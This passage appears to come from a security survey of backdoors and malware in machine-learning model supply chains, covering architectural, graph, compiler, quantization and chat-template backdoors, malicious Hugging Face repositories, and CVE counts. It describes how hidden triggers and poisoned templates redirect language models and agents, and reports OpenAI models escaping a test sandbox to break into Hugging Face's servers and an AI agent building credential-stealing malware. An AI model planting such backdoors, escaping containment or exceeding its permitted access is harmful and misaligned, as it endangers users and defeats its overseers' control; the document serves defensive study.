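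Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used an automatic search to find backdoored designs, but ordinary training soon cancelled almost all of those backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, is therefore too general when it describes architectural backdoors as immune to fine-tuning and to resetting the weights. The survey adds that, besides causing wrong answers, a malicious architecture can leak one user's results to another. This can happen when a server processes several users' requests together, as servers often do.

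### ShadowLogic

Some formats, such as ONNX, store a model as a graph of operations, so an attacker can add a backdoor by editing the file, without writing Python code or training anything. The security company HiddenLayer announced one such method, ShadowLogic, in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024). In a translation model, for example, the added operations could compare the input with a trigger and then select either the normal translation or one the attacker prepared.

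HiddenLayer demonstrated the method on image models and on Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method in *ShadowLogic* to disable a language model's safeguards. In HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic*, the altered graph changes web addresses in the commands that Phi-4, a later model, sends to other software.

According to HiddenLayer, these backdoors survive fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the operations. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) reports that they also survive conversion to other formats. But the backdoor lasts only as long as the user keeps the attacker's graph, so copying just the weights into a trusted library's version of the architecture removes it. Comparing the file's graph with the standard one for that architecture should reveal the added operations.

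### Malicious compilers

A deep learning compiler translates a model into a program optimised for a particular chip, often so that it can run on a phone. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a backdoor to the models it compiles. The attacker has to either control the victim's compiler, get malicious code accepted into it or distribute precompiled models.

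For text, the trigger is the pattern of gaps between occurrences of the word "and", which a writer can work into a normal-looking paragraph. The paper's example has seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, so there are 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The chosen pattern doesn't occur in Wikipedia. A determined defender who knew the scheme could perhaps try every pattern on a small model. For images, the trigger is a faint pattern in a 10-by-10-pixel patch with three colour values per pixel. That allows 2^300 patterns, far too many to search.

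The backdoor worked every time in the team's tests and never changed the answer to an input without the trigger. The original model doesn't contain the backdoor, and retraining it doesn't help because the compiler adds the backdoor again when it compiles the new version. In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the team considers it practically impossible to spot without knowing exactly what to look for.

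Users can run the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, and compare the answers. The noise would destroy this trigger, but the check doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need to know where their compiler came from and what went into it.

### When an honest compiler activates a backdoor

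An attacker can also exploit a compiler that nobody has tampered with. Computers round numbers after each step, so changing the steps can slightly change the result. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give this example of a compiler's simplification:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds them at different points. In the team's tests, compiling ordinary models changed their outputs by at most about a millionth and did not change their final answers.

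Chen and colleagues then built models in which such a difference changes the answer. For example, a picture with the trigger might produce the value 0.5000001 in the original model and 0.5000003 in the compiled one. The attacker sets a threshold of 0.5000002, so that the value reaches the next layer only after compilation, and trains the remaining layers to give a chosen wrong answer whenever it does. Pictures without the trigger stay below the threshold in both versions.

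The team tested six image models with three compilers, on two kinds of processor. The trigger worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time after compilation and no better than chance before it. Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as clean as models without a backdoor. Testing the compiled models on ordinary pictures wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since their outputs matched those of the uncompiled models more than 99.9% of the time.

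The attacker publishes the model and ideally knows which compiler the victim will use, because the attack's success with other compilers varied. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor without fully removing it. In two ten-category classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24.4% and 18.4%, still above the roughly 10% expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them, meaning patterns that make the compiled model's answer differ from the original's at least 80% of the time. They found these patterns by searching for pictures on which a model's two leading answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. Nobody planted the patterns, which cover a fairly large part of the picture, and they are closer to adversarial examples than to backdoors.

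### Models that misbehave after rounding

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a large model fits on a smaller computer. Suppose a tool rounds every weight to one decimal place. It turns 0.27 into 0.3, and does the same to any other number between 0.25 and 0.35. An attacker can therefore change the original weights within such ranges without affecting the rounded model. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described backdoors that become active only after rounding, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) applied the idea to language models:

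1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker works out the range within which each weight can change and still round to the same value.
3. The attacker trains the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight inside its range.

The published model behaves well, and rounding it brings back the malicious one.

Most GGUF models use a more complicated kind of rounding, which chooses the spacing between permitted values separately for each small block of weights. Changing one weight can then alter how its neighbours round, so an attacker can't calculate exact ranges. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this by estimating them. They let a weight move only towards its rounded value, for instance from 0.27 up to 0.3, and froze the weights that most affect the spacing. This doesn't guarantee the same rounded model, but it came close enough for the attack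 to work. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B with a common 4-bit format:

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which could attract users. The person who rounds the model and uploads the GGUF version may be an honest volunteer. Egashira and colleagues also made one model that wrote insecure code in all nine GGUF formats they tested, although the effect was weaker in some.

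Rounding is the trigger, so everyone who runs the rounded model gets the bad behaviour. This makes the attack easier to discover than one triggered by a secret phrase, if somebody tests the rounded version. But an attacker can combine the two kinds of trigger. *Qu-ANTI-zation* includes image models whose backdoor activates only when the model is rounded and the picture contains a trigger.

Adding small random changes to the weights before rounding can disrupt the attack by pushing some weights out of their ranges. The right amount depends on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the security of a Qwen model's code with little harm, but it made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably worse. For Llama, 0.0001 was enough. Further training before rounding would probably help too, since it also changes the weights.

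### How a chat template adds unseen text

Besides arranging a conversation as text and marking who wrote each part, many chat templates add words that the user never sees. For instance, the gardening group's template might include:

```jinja
{% if messages[0].role != "system" %}
You are a helpful gardening assistant.
{% endif %}
```

A conversation can start with a system message, which contains instructions from whoever runs the model. If there isn't one, this template supplies a default, and the model gives it the same authority.

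An attacker can turn a template into a backdoor by changing only a condition and a sentence. For example, the template could check whether the user's latest message contains "blue harbour" and, if so, add an instruction to answer in rhyme. A user who types that phrase gets a rhyming answer and can't see why. For any other message, the model reads exactly the text that a clean template would produce, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two templates.

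Jinja's sandboxed mode doesn't stop this, because the backdoor only chooses which words to include, as every chat template does.

Fogel demonstrated the technique on one model and disclosed it for the security company Pillar Security in July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the hidden instruction after the system message instead of before it.

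### Tests on 18 models and four engines

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with a clean template and with a backdoored one, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

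Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger. It fell to 14.8% when the template was backdoored and the prompt contained the trigger, but hardly changed when only one of the two was present. The wrong answers sounded confident. For example, one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Larger models usually followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. With the trigger, accuracy was 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they acknowledge their results don't prove it.

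In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so 90% of the time on average when the address was visible, 81% when it was inside a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives success rates "exceeding 80%", which doesn't hold for the encoded version. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The team repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Results from the other three engines differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because all four engines run the same template and pass the same text to the model.

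### Templates that redirect agents

A hidden instruction can do more damage if the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues tested a shopping agent in a fake shop with a fake card, using a template that activated when a page asked for a card number and security code. In all four trials in which the agent reached the checkout, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three other trials, in which it never reached the checkout.

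They also tested a programming agent, using the trigger "make it production ready". When given that request, the agent inserted a link to the attacker's script in the web page it was building, without telling the developer. The script would run whenever someone opened the page.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the strongest agents.

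The paper's claim that the attack bypasses every defence tested is slightly too strong. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks. Most of these defences look for malicious instructions in web pages, emails or tool descriptions, so they are poorly suited to an instruction in the system message.

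### Finding a poisoned template

The attacker doesn't need access to the original publisher's account. Developers usually release full-precision models, and volunteers convert them to GGUF and upload the results. Any of these volunteers could change the template before uploading the file. Retraining the weights wouldn't remove the backdoor, but replacing the template would.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scans produced no warning for the one model whose results they show. They had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company decided that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. Both responses resemble PyTorch's view that models are programs, but they are harder to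 defend here because few users know that a chat template can contain hidden instructions.

A template is readable text, so this backdoor is much easier to inspect than one in the weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a GGUF file's template with another copy, such as the original publisher's. The tool would also flag many harmless changes, since organisations often customise their templates. Fogel and colleagues propose that hubs scan for templates that check the user's words and then add a system instruction, but an attacker could disguise that pattern.

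Reviewing chat templates by hand may be practical. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A hub could have people read each template once, then label any file whose template nobody has reviewed.

### Malware stored in the weights

Attackers can also use a model merely as a container for malware. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier, which lost no more than 1% of its accuracy. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal did not detect the malware. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) explains that EvilModel overwrites weights that have little effect on the model's answers, and presents a simpler method that replaces the least significant digits of every weight.

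Loading or using the model doesn't start the malware, just as it doesn't start a program appended to a GGUF file. Another program has to extract the malware and run it, so EvilModel is a way to get files past a scanner, not a backdoor in the model. Retraining or rounding the weights would probably corrupt the malware.

| Hiding place | Whom the attacker must be or control | Trigger | Effect of retraining | What could reveal it |
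|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The publisher of the model's code | A pattern in the input | None for the checkerboard design, even from scratch | A path from the input to a late layer without trainable weights |
| Computation graph | The publisher of the model file | A chosen input | Fine-tuning leaves it in place, according to HiddenLayer | Comparing the graph with the standard architecture |
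| Malicious compiler | The compiler, or the supplier of compiled models | A pattern in the input | None | Tracing the compiler's origin; examining the compiled program, with great difficulty |
| Honest compiler | The publisher of the model | A pattern in the input, after compilation | Fine-tuning weakens it | No reliable method yet |
| Quantization | The publisher of the full-precision model | Rounding the weights | Probably disrupts it | Testing the rounded version |
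| Chat template | Anyone who redistributes the model | Chosen words in the conversation | None | Reading the template or comparing it with the original |
| EvilModel (not a backdoor) | The publisher of the model, plus a program on the victim's machine | None in the model | Probably corrupts the malware | Finding the program that extracts it |

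## Attacks through public model repositories

Researchers have published many ways to attack people who download models, but there is much less evidence of real attacks. Someone who finds a malicious file on a hub can't tell from the file why it was uploaded, or from its download count whether it harmed anyone.

### Early finds with unclear motives

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that researchers had uploaded it. It was similarly unclear who had made the nullifAI files of 2025 and why.

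A case from March 2026 is just as hard to classify. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. It had no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The file was online for three days and had 108 downloads. Some of the hub's scanners reported no issue, and the rest had not finished checking it. The account's name included "TestingSpace", so this may have been an experiment, but the pickle would still have given a stranger control of any computer that ran it.

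### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

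The script first showed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows, ran it in a hidden window. That started a series of downloads ending with a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed.

Victims started the script themselves, so the attack didn't need a flaw in a library or a dangerous model format. Because the final program was on another server, scanning the repository could not have revealed it, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the repository.

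The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name plus three digits. The fake popularity probably still helped the attacker, since real users are more likely to notice a highly ranked repository.

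Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They contained nearly the same script, and their names referred to well-known models. HiddenLayer reported no confirmed victims in either case, but the program was built to steal passwords, so the attacker almost certainly intended harm.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

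The clearest evidence of harm to users comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found seven accounts hosting 31 malicious repositories, most of which were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, whose owners load models through programs such as Xinference and GPUStack.

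The attack used trust_remote_code as designed and worked only on servers whose owners had turned the option on. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed other attackers' miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have made a server safe.

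Two of the scanners that Hugging Face runs, from Protect AI and JFrog, failed to flag the main repository. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful part was ordinary Python code.

Pluto Security found the first group of repositories through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the whole machine. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

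Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or about 16 cents for each of the repositories' more than 32,000 downloads. That is very little for machines with powerful processors, so most downloads probably didn't lead to much mining. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

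### Malware built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, an account published a fake version of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. Fourteen seconds later, the fake model's malicious code ran on the machine that had created the model. The code was designed to collect passwords and keys and upload them to Hugging Face, so that machine's secrets became public. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises what JFrog learned from the leaked data. ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had made the fake model. The leak included the agent's API key, database password and task list.

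The repository contained three separate ways to run code:

1. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had turned trust_remote_code on.
2. Two pickle files contained the same malicious code. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks them.
3. The chat template tried to reach the operating system. The sandbox in Transformers stops this, but some servers run templates without one.

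The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, which had been renamed, published a second malicious model. It had no weights or pickle files, so pickle scanners had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

Sending stolen data to Hugging Face also makes the theft harder to notice. A company that blocks connections to unknown websites may still allow its model servers to contact Hugging Face.

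Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two malicious models, the nine tests and two for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim. The agent was also running a phishing server, so this is unlikely to have been a harmless demonstration. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

### Two campaigns that used GGUF files

Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed.

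The two Mir2k models had a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders don't read. One model contained the program uncompressed, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. The other contained a compressed copy, which had none of the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise a program.

Both models had clean chat templates until the attacker replaced them on 26 November, two days after uploading the second model. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of text. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, extracted the hidden program and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, use the webcam and mine cryptocurrency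 while the computer was idle.

Fogel and colleagues had already shown in tests that a template can add hidden instructions. Düzgün found no earlier report of an attacker combining such a template with a program hidden in the same file and activating the template later. A user who inspects a repository once and then accepts updates automatically would miss the activation. The same account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release, presumably to fill them later.

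The timdedid models targeted AI agents instead. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The phrase is so common that the attack would have activated often, but only an agent with permission to run commands could have followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

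Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one timdedid model remained in the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Cornelißen (2026) confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the copy's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

### How rare malicious models are

Five malicious repositories out of the 3,273,389 scanned is a rate of about 1.5 per million. Most of those repositories don't contain GGUF files, so a smaller group is more relevant to a user who wants one. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories.

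People looking for uncensored models face an even higher rate. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with such tags in July. The number may have changed by November, so the last row below is only a rough guide.

| Group of repositories | Number in the group | Malicious repositories per million |
|---|---|---|
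| All public models | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| Models in GGUF format | 226,310 | 22 |
| Models tagged "uncensored" or similar | More than 6,500 | Up to about 770 |

The last rate is about one in 1,300. Attackers choose what to imitate, so the risk to the people they target can be much higher than the average for the whole hub.

Each of these rates covers only what one scan found on one day. The five models appeared between 21 and 24 November, so the same scan a week earlier would have found none of them. Suppose that attackers uploaded five malicious models every week and Hugging Face removed them a week later. A scan on any day would find about five, but attackers would upload 260 in a year.

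The scan's published methods look only for suspicious chat templates and for data after the weights in GGUF files, so they would miss a backdoor in the weights and probably also malicious Python code like that in the Qwen2 campaign. A copy of that campaign's main repository was still online at the end of October but doesn't appear in the scan's results. Either Hugging Face had removed it by 26 November or the scan failed to detect it.

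Adding the other malicious models from 2026 raises the total to 46, or about 14 per million of the models online in November. The March case involved one repository, the fake Privacy Filter and its relatives seven, the Qwen2 campaign 31 and the AI agent two, in addition to Malspark's five. This is still a minimum, because it leaves out any that nobody found or reported.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much higher rate in an older study, *Models Are Codes*. They monitored more than 705,000 models on a copy of Hugging Face for over three months and found 91 malicious ones, or about 129 per million. They searched for malicious code in saved models, including pickle files, so the difference doesn't show that the hub has become safer. Their total may also include researchers' demonstrations, such as JFrog's from the same year.

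Attackers can also misuse the hub without publishing a model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces to promote fake cheats for computer games. Spaces are small web applications hosted on the site, so a scan of model repositories would miss them. At least one installer for the fake cheats contained a data-stealing program.

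### Why downloads are not victims

The five GGUF models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün calls these "2400+ Victims" in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. As with library downloads, one machine may download a model many times, and security researchers also download malicious files to study them. Faisal reports that the total reached 2,807 by 28 November, the day after Düzgün published the findings, so some of the later downloads may have come from people investigating the attack.

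A download also causes no harm unless something else happens:

| Case | Reported downloads | What else had to happen | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | The user runs the script on Windows | None confirmed |
| Fake Qwen2 models | More than 32,000 | The server loads the model with trust_remote_code on | About $5,000 in mining income; nine machines seen mining |
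| AI agent's models | Not reported | The user allows bundled code or loads the files without the usual restrictions | Only the agent's own secrets |
| Mir2k | 1,946 | The user pastes the model's line into PowerShell | None confirmed |
| timdedid | 482 on Hugging Face | An agent with permission to run commands follows the instruction | None confirmed |

Mir2k's number must also be corrected because anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template with instructions for starting it.

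Download counts can also be too low because they leave out copies on other sites, such as the one on Ollama. A lack of confirmed victims isn't strong evidence that there were none. Victims of password theft may never learn which file was responsible, and those who do have little reason to tell the researchers who found it.

Of the cases in the table, therefore, only the Qwen2 campaign has good evidence of harm to people who loaded a model. The others look like attempts to cause harm.

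### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious documented attack of 2026 targeted Hugging Face itself and used a dataset instead of a model. OpenAI models carried it out while the company was testing their hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym. The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI, they then looked on Hugging Face for material that would help them complete the test.

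Hugging Face's servers open each uploaded dataset to show its first rows on the website. Some dataset formats have features that can do more than list values, and the models exploited two of these features between 11 and 13 July.

HDF5, a common format for scientific data, lets a file refer to another file for some of its contents. The models uploaded an HDF5 dataset that referred to files on Hugging Face's own server. The server opened those files and returned their contents as if they were rows of data, which revealed credentials for the company's internal systems. The ONNX external data flaws came from a similar mistake.

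The second route was a template in a dataset's metadata. Templates there can shorten long lists of file names. For example, `garden-{{ 2 + 3 }}.csv` becomes "garden-5.csv". Hugging Face's server ran the templates in Jinja without a sandbox, so a malicious one could run commands on the server. llama-cpp-python had also run chat templates without a sandbox until May 2024.

The two companies describe the first route differently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that both routes ran code and calls the first a "remote-code dataset loader". OpenAI says the first route only read files, but agrees that the template ran code. OpenAI's account is probably more precise, because it was written later and describes the agents' steps in more detail. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

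Zhao and colleagues had already found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets in 2024. Those scripts threatened people who downloaded a dataset, whereas in July 2026 the hub's own servers automatically processed the malicious files.

This case involved confirmed harm. The models ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

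To investigate the attack, Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its own software packages were clean. But an attacker may be able to change a public model without breaking into the hub. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's models found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Anyone else who found those credentials could have used them to replace files in any repositories the accounts controlled.

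## Counts and forecasts of reported vulnerabilities

Vulnerability statistics cover only flaws that have been reported and assigned a number by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). They exclude most malicious models, as well as the leaked passwords that could have let a stranger replace files on Hugging Face. The CVE catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025 and about 100,000 by mid-November 2026. Estimates of how many concern AI vary enormously, mainly because analysts define an AI vulnerability differently.

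### How a flaw becomes an "AI vulnerability"

To decide which CVE records concern AI, analysts usually start by searching them for a list of words. This search can miss flaws that an attack on an AI system depends on. The video attack on vLLM needed a memory error in FFmpeg, and the flaws in the two programs have separate CVE records. A search for AI products would find the vLLM record but probably not the FFmpeg one, which describes a video decoder.

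Many of the dangers in model files never receive a CVE. PyTorch's policy doesn't treat code in untrusted models as a vulnerability, so the best-known way for a model to run code adds almost nothing to the CVE total. Backdoors in weights don't normally receive CVEs either. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* says that CVE data also leaves out jailbreaks, false information that models make up, and attacks that extract training data.

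Real flaws can also go uncounted because nobody publishes a record of them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to search other organisations' software for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the project had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVEs. Some findings may be duplicates, mistakes or flaws still waiting for a fix, so the difference isn't a count of hidden vulnerabilities.

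One CVE can also cover several bugs. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, reports that an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, so at least 95 of those bugs had no CVE of their own.

### TrendAI's count from 2018 to 2025

The most detailed yearly series comes from Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from TrendAI, which is part of Trend Micro. They searched a database of 330,239 CVEs for keywords, then had a language model check each match and assign it to one or more of eight subjects. This gave 6,086 AI-related CVEs over eight years:

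| Year | All CVEs | AI-related CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

In 2025 the AI-related count grew by 34.6%, about twice as fast as the catalogue as a whole (17.9%).

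Of the 6,086 CVEs, 3,127 (51.4%) concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. Most are memory errors that let someone who can already run programs on a machine gain more control over it. People also use graphics processors for games and video, so many of these flaws would exist and matter even without machine learning. Excluding all the hardware CVEs reduces the eight-year total to 2,959.

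Hardware now makes up a smaller share of the count. Girnus and colleagues forecast 1,000 to 1,300 hardware CVEs for 2026, which they describe as a rise of 10% to 43%. That implies about 909 in 2025, well under half of that year's total.

The count nearly tripled in 2021, which the TrendAI team attributes to Google's security audit of TensorFlow. The team calls this spike artificial, although the flaws were real and most had presumably been in the software for some time before Google looked for them. The count didn't fall back afterwards, perhaps because the audits continued. Closer scrutiny may also be raising the count for other AI software. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, which the team expects to produce more reports.

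At least a few of the labels look wrong. The team assigned 102 CVEs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use other software. Of these, 95 are from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must be from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Seven errors would hardly affect the total, but mistakes in larger categories would be harder to notice.

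The severity figures are also uncertain. The report describes nearly half of the scored vulnerabilities (1,593 of 3,257) as high or critical, meaning a CVSS score of at least 7. The other 2,829 vulnerabilities have no score, so the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 73%. The number of high and critical flaws rose by 32% in 2025, slightly less than the total number rose, so there is no sign that the typical AI flaw was becoming more severe.

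### Narrower counts

Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, searched CVE records for a short list of names and phrases, such as PyTorch, vLLM, Claude Code and "prompt injection". The list omits graphics drivers, Keras and ONNX, so a flaw in any of these would count only if its record contained another term on the list.

Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) uses the narrowest definition of an AI vulnerability. The company accuses other vendors of exaggerating, citing one that reported over 400 AI vulnerabilities in 2024 by including almost any flaw in a related programming interface.

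| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | Keyword matches checked by a language model, including hardware | 1,583 | 2,130 |
| Cisco Talos | Records containing listed product names or phrases | 168 | 330 |
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 4 | 13, for part of the year |

Cisco Talos counts 48,196 CVEs of all kinds in 2025, within 0.1% of TrendAI's total, so these differences come from the definitions rather than the underlying catalogue. The definition also affects the growth rate, since Talos's count of AI-related CVEs nearly doubled in a year when TrendAI's rose by about a third.

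Fluency Security is right that broad definitions inflate the total, but its count is too low. Its list for 2025 omits CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader, and CVE-2025-1550, which let a Keras model run code, although both were public by April 2025. The list also includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a program for adjusting a computer's motherboard settings.

*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), from the security company Kaspersky, comes closest to a count for 2026. It reports 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language model services between April and June, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. Critical vulnerabilities rose more slowly, almost fivefold to 119, so their share of the total fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth.

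These numbers can't simply extend TrendAI's series. A tenth of 935 is about 94, whereas TrendAI's average for a quarter of 2025 was 533, so Kaspersky's definition must be much narrower. Kaspersky also takes entries from GitHub's advisories and a Russian database, and some of those may have no CVE. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* attributes over 200 of the quarter's CVEs to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. If the 935 includes all of them, OpenClaw accounts for more than a fifth of the total.

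### How the forecasts for 2026 did

Girnus and colleagues predicted 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs in 2026, and thought these could exceed 5% of all CVEs that year. Both can be true only if the year's total is below 72,000, since 5% of 72,000 is 3,600.

It has gained many more. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the catalogue, had 97,664 the next morning. Five per cent of 100,000 is 5,000, far above TrendAI's range. A count inside the range would be at most 3.6% of 100,000, a smaller share than in 2025, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

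TrendAI does not appear to have published a new count, but Kaspersky's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the first quarter of 2026 was no higher than the last quarter of 2025, and that the count then stayed at its April-to-June level for the rest of the year:

94 + 3 × 935 = 2,899

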